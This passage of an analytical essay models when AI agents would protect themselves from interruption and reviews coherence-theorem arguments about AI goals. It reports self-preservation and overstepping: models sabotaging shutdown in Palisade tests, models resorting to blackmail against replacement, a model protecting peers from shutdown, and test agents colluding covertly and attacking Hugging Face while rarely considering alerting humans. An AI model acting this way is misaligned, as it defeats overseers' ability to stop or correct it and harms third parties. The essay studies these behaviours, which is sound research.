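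Now suppose two agents each do the same two tasks in sequence. Each task has three steps and is worth 1 if finished, and an interruption ends only the task in progress. Acquiring protection still lowers an agent's score by 0.05, but the protection lasts through both tasks. The first agent values both tasks, so protection is worth 2 × 0.0297, or about 0.059, and the agent acquires it. The second agent values only the task it is doing, so protection is worth only about 0.030 to it on each task, and it never acquires any.

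Long tasks can therefore produce a subgoal in an agent that has no lasting goal. A lasting goal adds a reason to accumulate, because the agent also counts benefits to later tasks. Across 100 of these three-step tasks, an agent that valued them all would give up to 2.97 for lasting protection, while an agent without a lasting goal would still give no more than 0.030.

Both agents will buy protection if the tasks are long enough, so the purchase alone doesn't show which kind of goal an agent has. Offering a choice between single-task and permanent protection would better distinguish them. Suppose each task has ten steps, protection for one task costs 0.05, and permanent protection costs 0.08. The agent with a per-task goal buys single-task protection every time, while an agent that values even two of the tasks buys permanent protection, because protecting two tasks separately would cost 0.10.

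The distinction between per-task goals and lasting goals becomes less useful when a single task is very long. An operator might tell the assistant to run a travel company for a year. That is one task, but it includes every booking the company makes, so the assistant has a reason in January to acquire resources that will help in November. Until the year ended, it would act much like an agent with a lasting goal.

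### Changing the assumptions

The six-step threshold depends on protection deducting only 0.05 from the value of the task. If the deduction is 0.50, protection is worthwhile only from 69 steps on, and if it is 1 or more, protection is never worthwhile, because the whole task is worth only 1. Operators can increase the deduction by making the off switch hard to reach and by watching for attempts to reach it. They can also interrupt less often. With a 0.1% risk of interruption per step and the original deduction of 0.05, the threshold is 52 steps.

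The model also leaves out side effects. An agent that tried to avoid them would count damage to the off switch as a further loss. Drexler mentions low-impact AI systems, which try to minimize significant unintended consequences, and suggests that a system could learn what people consider significant from the vast written record of human approval and disapproval. If the agent counts disabling the switch as a loss of 0.20, the total loss is 0.25 and the threshold rises to 29 steps. With a penalty of this size, disabling the switch is still worthwhile if the task is long enough.

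Suppose instead that the robot's instructions limit its means by telling it to fetch the coffee but, with absolute priority, to let anyone stop it. If it really gives the second instruction priority, it won't protect itself from being stopped, however little effort that would take and however long the task is. The original coffee example is alarming partly because the robot has only one instruction and no other concerns to weigh against it.

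In the model, every interruption is also a pure loss. In practice, people often stop a machine because they have changed their minds or seen it make a mistake. If people interrupted the robot only when they no longer wanted coffee, protecting it from interruption would save only deliveries they didn't want. Russell's own proposed remedy builds on this point by making machines uncertain about what people want, so that they treat an attempt to switch them off as information about it.

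Finally, the agents in the model share nothing. Suppose two agents each have one three-step task and care only about their own. Neither would buy protection alone. If they can communicate and one purchase covers them both, each can pay 0.025 for protection that is worth 0.030 to it. Together they buy what the single agent with two tasks bought, although neither values both tasks.

Sharing matters even more in a large group. In a group of 1,200 such agents, one agent would give up the full 0.05 to protect everybody if it valued each of the other tasks at 0.06% of its own. Drexler's designs avoid this by using copies that have no memory of earlier problems and giving each one only the information its task requires. He thinks collusion is more likely when the actors are few and similar, when they can see one another's moves, and when a plan can succeed without everyone's cooperation.

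### Shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, Palisade told each model that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then told the models explicitly to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

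Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. The rate varied widely between models and depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where operators normally put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

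Researchers at Google DeepMind examined a similar set-up in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They suspected that the models' instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance warning of a shutdown. The figure rose to 84% when the researchers told it beforehand that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply, and to 100% when they added that this instruction took precedence over all others.

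They then tried to provoke a survival drive by telling Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each with the clarified instructions. When the researchers went back to the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time.

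This last result is what the interruption model predicts for a per-task goal, because once the answers are in, an interruption can no longer prevent the model from achieving that goal. A model that valued its continued operation, or wanted to be available for later tasks, would have had as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. Such a model might still comply because it cared more about following instructions. Also, even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The Google DeepMind researchers accept that a mild preference for survival could exist, but argue that this environment is too sensitive to wording to reveal one.

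It is also unclear whether the models believed the shutdown was real. Gemini's written reasoning often treated the message as part of a puzzle. In 89% of the cases where it had advance warning and still failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that getting round the message was the real challenge. One reader still found the behaviour odd, arguing that if you were told to take a maths quiz and hand over your pen if anyone asked for it, you wouldn't hide the pen. A defender of the puzzle interpretation compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player assumes this is another trick.

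The Google DeepMind researchers also tested Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than their own. They acknowledge that the wording that brought full compliance may therefore fail in a slightly different environment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models may already resist shutdown in some situations, but asks whether this justifies expecting future models to resist when doing so would be catastrophic. It adds that most of Palisade's results for twelve of its thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

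Both groups connect the resistance to unfinished work, so the tests support the claim that a per-task goal can produce a convergent subgoal. They give only limited support to the claim that the same subgoal recurs under different goals, because the models had just one kind of task. They give no good reason to believe that the models have a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

### Rediscovering a subgoal in every session

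Readers of the Google DeepMind post disagreed about whether the lack of a lasting goal should reassure anyone. A defender of the post distinguished two forms of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model's current task. In the general form, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The defender thought the narrow form fully explained the results.

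A critic replied that the worry was entirely about the narrow form. If a model began each session with a different goal and concluded each time that staying in operation and gaining resources would help, the critic said, this would create "approximately the same risk model" as a single lasting goal, because every session would pursue much the same subgoals. Clear instructions could stop a model from resisting shutdown, but developers could not list every other harmful action that might serve a goal.

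The defender answered that people who can control the model's goal in each session can also limit how it pursues that goal. For example, they could tell the model that its top priority is never to do anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. If models obey such instructions, they are powerful and dangerous tools, but people can still direct them. A model with its own goal in every context would be dangerous in its own right, because the same instruction might not work.

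The critic is right that recurring subgoals can do harm without a lasting goal. Whether that harm builds up across the sessions the critic describes depends on whether anything carries over between them, such as passwords that nobody cancels or notes that a later session can read.

A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* called resistance for the sake of the current task a "myopic precursor" of general self-preservation, and expected a gradient between the two rather than a sharp line. The value of protection does rise smoothly with the number of steps in a task. But concern for later tasks can vary independently of task length, since an agent could guard a thousand-step task with great persistence and have no interest in the next one.

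Some experiments are harder to explain as models trying to finish a task. One reader of the Google DeepMind post cited a study in which Anthropic put models in a simulated company that planned to replace them. Most of the models resorted to blackmail, even though Anthropic had given them no explicit goal and told them the replacement shared their goals. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others distrusted what they had read about the replacement, or reasoned that losing them must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, so the study doesn't separate a wish to survive from other motives, but an interrupted assignment can't fully explain the blackmail.

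Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes another awkward case, in which researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the goal's importance either.

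In the interruption model, an agent with a per-task goal has no reason to protect another agent that isn't helping with its task. Gemini may have had a broader concern for its peer, or it may have imitated the loyalty people show in similar stories. Neither motive would come from the assigned task. To count as a cross-context goal, the motive would also have to guide the model in settings unrelated to shutdown.

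### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered the reports that OpenAI and two outside research organisations published on 26 August. For one of these, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Because the records were so long, they relied heavily on AI to read them, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

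OpenAI had given each agent an exercise in computer security. The agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and the instructions said that other approaches would fail. The designers of the evaluation estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible, because the weakness can't be used that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

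The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so wanting them doesn't explain the attack. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, and METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they had. In terms of the interruption model, they went to great lengths to protect themselves from a risk that didn't exist. An agent's subgoals depend on what it believes about its situation, so the real risks don't reliably predict what it will do.

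METR used an AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results carefully. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or access credentials. So agents with different exercises looked for many of the same resources, which is good evidence that subgoals recur. The evidence would be stronger if the exercises had been less alike and the agents hadn't all been trying to satisfy the same imagined scorer. The attack also shows skill transfer, because the agents applied abilities meant for test programs to a real company's systems.

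The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the exercise was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and refused to join, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

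This makes it less likely that people can keep per-task goals safe by stating limits on means. The instructions included such a limit, and the agents discussed it at length, but they treated it mostly as a risk to their score. In the model, a rule treated this way is only another penalty, and a strong enough reason to finish the task will outweigh it. The rule that worked in the Google DeepMind tests had explicit priority over the task. Nobody has shown whether the agents here would have followed such a rule.

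The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain. Some risked failing their own exercises so that others could learn from the attempt. One agent that had nearly used up its computing budget passed its findings to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. Cotra, one of the investigators, calls this "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and stresses that the agents' projects outlasted any single agent's run.

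Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose by helping. But an agent that cares only about its own exercise also has nothing to gain by helping. The volunteers might have been following instructions, since agents received requests from one another, and one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations. Or they might have had some concern for the group. At least one agent put its own task first, cancelling an experiment that would have helped the others because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

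A commenter on Cotra's post offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task and that communicating and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. This explains most of the motives METR found, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chances of success.

Whatever the motive, the agents accumulated knowledge and access from one run to the next. In the two-task model, only an agent that valued later tasks had a reason to do this. Here, a shared record and a willingness to contribute were enough, even if no single agent had a lasting goal. The conditions also match those Drexler associated with collusion. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, they could read one another's messages, and the attack could proceed even when an individual agent refused. The number of agents was the only condition that should have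 made cooperation harder, but it did not do so.

The incident doesn't show that the agents had a cross-context goal, since METR studied one evaluation over a few days. Several OpenAI researchers said that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, so part of the behaviour was already established. A stronger test would be to give the same model an unrelated task, such as booking a trip, with the same opportunity to help its peers but no scorer. If the model still gave up its own task to help them, the security exercise could not explain its behaviour.

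## What coherence theorems say about having goals

METR's records of the Hugging Face attack don't show whether any of the agents' goals would have outlasted the security exercise. Some writers on AI risk have tried to answer questions like this with coherence theorems, which connect a few rules about preferences with the existence of a utility function. They argue that if an agent's preferences break the rules, a clever trader can get it to give up things it values and get nothing in return. A very capable agent would not let that happen, they say, so it must have a utility function, which looks a lot like a goal.

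### The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of an umbrella. Suppose getting wet is worth 0, staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so it is better to take it. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving it has an expected utility of 7, so it is better to leave it.

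In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this pattern. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, sets out their four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In plain words, they are:

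- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
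- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

The numbers come from the agent's choices. Suppose the travel assistant prefers a train to a bus and a bus to no trip at all. Let the train be worth 1 and no trip 0. If the assistant is indifferent between a certain bus and a 70% chance of the train (with no trip otherwise), the bus must be worth 0.7. The assistant must then prefer a 40% chance of the train to a 50% chance of the bus, because 0.40 is more than 0.35.

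A utility function of this kind summarizes preferences the agent already has. It may not measure how much the agent values each outcome. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether it does so even for an agent that cares only about its wealth.

### Paying three times for one apple

The part of the argument about losses comes from money pumps, not from the theorem. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with, although it finds each trade acceptable. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. The agent has an apple and a dollar, and will pay 10 cents to swap any fruit for one it prefers.

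| Trade | The agent gives up | It receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 10 cents | Quince | $0.90 |
| 2 | Quince and 10 cents | Pear | $0.80 |
| 3 | Pear and 10 cents | Apple | $0.70 |

The agent has its apple back and is 30 cents poorer. After ten trades it has a quince and no money. Its preferences violate transitivity, and no utility function can represent them, because the apple would have to be worth more than itself.

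This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the agent knew all three offers were coming, it could reason backwards and see that accepting a pear leads to paying for an apple, which it likes less than the quince it holds. It would therefore stop at the quince, having paid 10 cents for a fruit it prefers. Philosophers look for pumps that work even when the agent knows every offer in advance, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an argument of this kind for each of the four axioms.

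### From avoiding losses to pursuing a goal

The argument about AI then runs as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms, it is liable to lose something it values and gain nothing it values in return.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.
3. Their preferences will therefore satisfy the axioms.
4. By the theorem, they will choose as if they were maximizing the expected value of a utility function.
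5. A system that maximizes a utility function pursues a goal, and so it will also pursue convergent subgoals such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

Thornley reconstructs the argument in much this way and traces it to a 2007 paper by Omohundro. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only the step from 3 to 4. The other steps depend on what AI systems will be like and on what counts as a loss or a goal.

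Some coherence arguments assume from the start that the agent has a goal. *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues that anyone who consistently tries to push the future in one direction has to maximize expected utility. Even if this is right, it establishes only how an agent with a goal should pursue it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected to step 5. Take the complete history of everything a system observes and does, and define a utility function as follows:

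U(h) = 1 if h is the history that the system actually produces, and 0 if h is any other history

The system maximizes U whatever it does, because nothing else it could have done would score higher. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the same holds for an "agent" that does nothing.

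The fruit trader also maximizes a utility function if it wanted that particular series of swaps. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come home. She ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't lost anything by her own standards, because she wanted to be in Paris for a while. A series of trades counts as a loss only if we assume that the agent cares about what it ends up with and not about how it got there.

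If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, then knowing that a system maximizes one doesn't help us predict what it will do, including whether it will seek resources or resist shutdown. Shah accepts that the coherence argument works if we assume that the system cares about fairly simple things. But he says that we have then assumed it has goals and are only working out the consequences.

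### Agents and devices

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses why people describe some systems as having goals, which is that the description helps them predict what those systems will do. Fernandez imagines sending someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot's behaviour. The program could simply print "twitch" repeatedly, or it could model the whole world and work out which action best satisfies Shah's utility function. The second version would be much longer and predict nothing more. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximizer. Under this definition, a chess program would probably count as goal-directed, and the robot would not.

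Shah replied that if this is meant as an argument for AI risk, it would apply to laptops too. Many people with no technical knowledge find it easiest to predict a laptop by imagining that it wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. He also thought Fernandez's proposal was compatible with his own aim of getting people to base arguments about risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization. Another reader pointed out that to find the shortest program that predicts a new AI system, we would already need to know a good deal about how it behaves, including whether it would deceive us.

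Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. Langosco and colleagues later used a test of this form to tell agents with a goal from devices that follow a fixed rule. If a system is equally likely to be an agent or a device at the start, then

P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and D is their probability if it is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

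Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move based on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of them. The agents headed for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The odds below follow from the probabilities given in the paper.

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in a circle for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
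| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In another trial, the system followed the walls, and the method favoured describing it as a device that turns when it meets a wall. An observer might instead say that it wanted to avoid the walls. The result depends partly on which goals were considered. Orseau and colleagues included only the four balloons, so no agent in the comparison had the goal of avoiding walls.

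In the most relevant trial, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another before reaching it. When the method allowed only agents with a single fixed goal, a device was the better description by about a trillion to one. When it also allowed agents that occasionally change goals, an agent was the better description by about 700 trillion to one. A system can therefore behave very much like an agent without having one goal throughout. An observer who considered only single goals might conclude that the travel and software assistant had no goals.

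### Coherence as a pressure

Grace thinks Shah's objection shows only that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directed behaviour, and that coherence could still make such behaviour more likely. She also argues that looking coherent from outside isn't enough, because an agent's actual preferences may conflict. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off.

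Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. One could invent a utility function that these choices maximize. But if the assistant just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

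Grace describes three ways such a reason could have an effect. The agent might revise its own preferences, its makers might revise them, or more coherent agents might win in competition. She expects the result to resemble the original agent with less conflict. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on giving about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting an exact sequence of twitches. The agent will also waste less, so it will pursue what it wants more effectively. Similarly, a company gets more done if it doesn't keep replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans.

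Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts lists what it would take for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the conflict, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the agent must respond by becoming more coherent, and it must be able to change its preferences. Grace notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and gives the Allais paradox as an example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is their utility function, the first preference requires

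0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0)

and the second requires the opposite. No utility function allows both, but people who choose this way seem to manage.

In a comment on Grace's post, Ngo replied that he thought the main problem was that nobody had explained what it means for a real system to maximize expected utility, rather than how likely AI systems are to become coherent. Grace relies on preferences inside the agent, but she describes a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. This also describes behaviour, so Shah's objection applies to it. Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but trying to maximize them would not help a doctor much in designing an artificial liver.

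Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, countered that if someone proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat involves a quantity like health points, that would be a great advance in medicine, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that such a proof might help doctors set priorities, but not that it would help them understand a liver. Ngo's reply seems right for the question of where an AI system's goals come from, since that depends on how the system works inside.

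Grace and Shah ended up close to agreement. Both thought that pressure toward coherence might turn a system that weakly has goals into one that strongly has them, but didn't think it gives a reason to expect goals in a system that has none. If they are right, this pressure could make the assistant pursue its trip to Vienna more efficiently without giving it any goal beyond the trip.

### Preferences with gaps

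Thornley objects to step 1 because he found that none of the results people have called coherence theorems shows what it claims. Some don't concern losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns losses, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Some readers thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, but his main point is about completeness and doesn't depend on which results are called coherence theorems.

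An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes it prefer that pot. If it has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, it still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with preferential gaps has incomplete preferences. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) considers such preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and argues for revising decision theory to allow for them.

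A gap seems to make a money pump possible. The agent has the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference either way, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the same egg in exchange for the album and one dollar. The agent again has no preference, so it may accept and end up with its original egg and one dollar less. If it tosses a coin at each offer, this happens a quarter of the time.

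Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both offers. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

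Others disagreed about whether a rule like this is enough. Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless, but in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argued that they do lead to avoidable losses. Petersen (2023) answered in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent looks at the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that uses this rule and reasons backwards will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proof doesn't cover the fruit trader, because it assumes that the agent's preferences don't go in a circle.

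After giving up the egg, such an agent always refuses the egg minus a dollar, just as if it preferred the album. This raises the worry that it will come to behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it could equally well have chosen the water. If the agent later meets options it had never thought of, its choices may close some of the gaps in its preferences. Petersen proves that this narrowing is limited, and that it doesn't happen if no new options appear. A critic replied that the narrowing still happens, but all at once, when the agent picks its plan. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design agents that will let people shut them down.

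Gustafsson's defence of the axioms also depends on completeness, which he argues for first and then assumes in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. A defender of his approach could say that options an agent has already given up should not matter. If two agents have the same preferences and the same album, it is odd for one to refuse an offer that the other may accept, just because it once owned an egg. This is a serious point about rationality, but as Thornley observes, Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while step 3 is a prediction about what AI systems will be like. A developer could build a system that keeps a record of what it has given up, whether or not the rule it follows is rational.

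Incomplete preferences are harder to defend under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. The left box seems better, because it offers the same chances of egg and album plus a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Philosophers call this problem opaque sweetening, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss it in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents another puzzle about incomplete preferences under uncertainty and asks whether it shows that rationality requires complete ones, which is still disputed.

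In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales assesses the whole argument as it applies to AI. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Bales rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximizer will do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that Bales thinks maximizing can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. The fruit example suggests why. An agent with preferences about 1,000 items would have 499,500 pairs to compare. If it rarely meets a trader who could exploit a mistake, it may do better to accept an occasional loss of 30 cents.

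Developers can also train a system in ways that don't push it towards maximizing. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which considers systems with absolute prohibitions, points out that coherence arguments assume that training rewards only the value of outcomes. If developers also reward a system for obeying a prohibition, it need not learn to break that prohibition for a better outcome.

### World states and contexts of choice

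Even if an AI system's preferences satisfy all four axioms, what we can conclude about its goals depends on what we count as an outcome.

If outcomes are states of the world, such as who has which fruit and how much money, the axioms rule out a great deal. An agent that pays 30 cents to end up with the fruit it started with has made a mistake, even if it enjoyed the swaps, because enjoyment isn't part of the outcome. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), Wentworth likewise argues that coherence has real content in at least one simple kind of environment. A coherent assistant with preferences over states of the world would have a single ranking that covers both trips and programs. If it would give up two repaired programs for one completed trip while booking trips, it would do the same while repairing programs. This is close to a cross-context goal. However, we have assumed that the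 assistant has preferences about trips and programs whichever job it is doing, and that these preferences stay the same from Monday to Tuesday. The theorem supports neither assumption, because it concerns preferences at a single time.

Outcomes may also include the context in which the agent chooses. Grace agrees that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent and has no obvious internal reason to change. A red ball on Tuesday is a different outcome from a red ball on Wednesday. An assistant might likewise value an hour saved at €15 when it books trips and €40 when it repairs programs. It might lose money to somebody who dealt with it in both contexts, but its preferences would satisfy every axiom. If we drop completeness, even more variation may be reasonable. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues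 that it could then be rational to choose differently among the same options when their description changes.

The assistant would still have one utility function, but that function could consist of separate goals for separate contexts. Its ranking of outcomes would be consistent even if it valued an hour saved on Monday differently from an hour saved on Tuesday.

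## Whether the risk of exploitation makes preferences agree across contexts

If capable systems avoid losing resources to people who deal with them in more than one context, the risk of exploitation could make their trade-offs consistent across those contexts. That would be a step towards a cross-context goal.

### Four units of storage become one

Suppose the assistant has storage and computing time that it can trade. When it books trips, it needs computing time to compare fares, so it will give 2 units of storage for 1 unit of computing time. When it repairs programs, it needs storage for copies of the code, so it will give 2 units of computing time for 1 unit of storage. Its preferences are consistent within each job.

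| Time | Trade | Storage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Monday | None | 4 | 0 |
| Monday, booking a trip | Gives 4 storage for 2 computing time | 0 | 2 |
| Tuesday, repairing a program | Gives 2 computing time for 1 storage | 1 | 0 |

The assistant found each trade acceptable at the time, but it has lost 3 units of storage. It prefers 4 units to 1 on either job, so it is worse off by both of its standards. A second round of the same trades would leave it with a quarter of a unit.

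In general, suppose the assistant gives *a* units of storage for 1 unit of computing time on trips, and *b* units of computing time for 1 unit of storage on repairs. Each round leaves it with 1/(*ab*) of its previous storage, so it loses storage whenever *ab* is more than 1. Unlike the fruit trader, whose preferences went in a circle within one context, the assistant has circular preferences only when we combine those from Monday and Tuesday.

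Yudkowsky gives an example with the same structure in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, and trades all her apples for 2 more oranges. She then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she is 3 apples worse off, however much she values an orange.

### What the loss requires

The assistant loses storage in this way only if three things are true:

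- Whatever it holds at the end of one job is still there at the start of the next.
- It can trade on both jobs.
- Somebody or something links the trades, such as a supplier that serves both jobs or a market that is open on both days.

If the operator takes back all supplies on Monday night and issues 4 new units of storage on Tuesday morning, the loss disappears. The assistant begins the repair with 4 units of storage and no computing time to trade, so it still has 4 units after Tuesday's trading. Its exchange rates differ as much as before, but nobody can exploit the difference.

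The assistant is exploited only if it also gets nothing from the computing time while holding it. If it uses the 2 units on Monday to find a cheaper fare, then, like Grace's traveller to Paris, it has paid for something it wanted, and it has no computing time left to trade on Tuesday.

The size of the loss depends on prices. In a market where 1 unit of storage always costs 1 unit of computing time, the assistant would swap 4 units of storage for 4 of computing time on Monday and swap them back on Tuesday, losing nothing except any fees. With a 5% fee on each trade, it would have 3.61 units left after one round and about 1.43 after ten. Thornley distinguishes an agent that loses something it values from one that is exploited, where the loss is someone else's gain. If nobody collected the 5%, the assistant would lose storage without being exploited, and nobody would have a reason to keep the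 trades going.

### Trading against people's inconsistencies

Psychologists and economists have studied a similar mismatch in people. Someone may choose lottery A, which has a high chance of a small prize, over lottery B, which has a low chance of a large one. But when asked the lowest price she would accept for each ticket, she says $3 for A and $5 for B. Her preferences differ between two contexts, choosing and pricing. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and then buy A from her for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 poorer.

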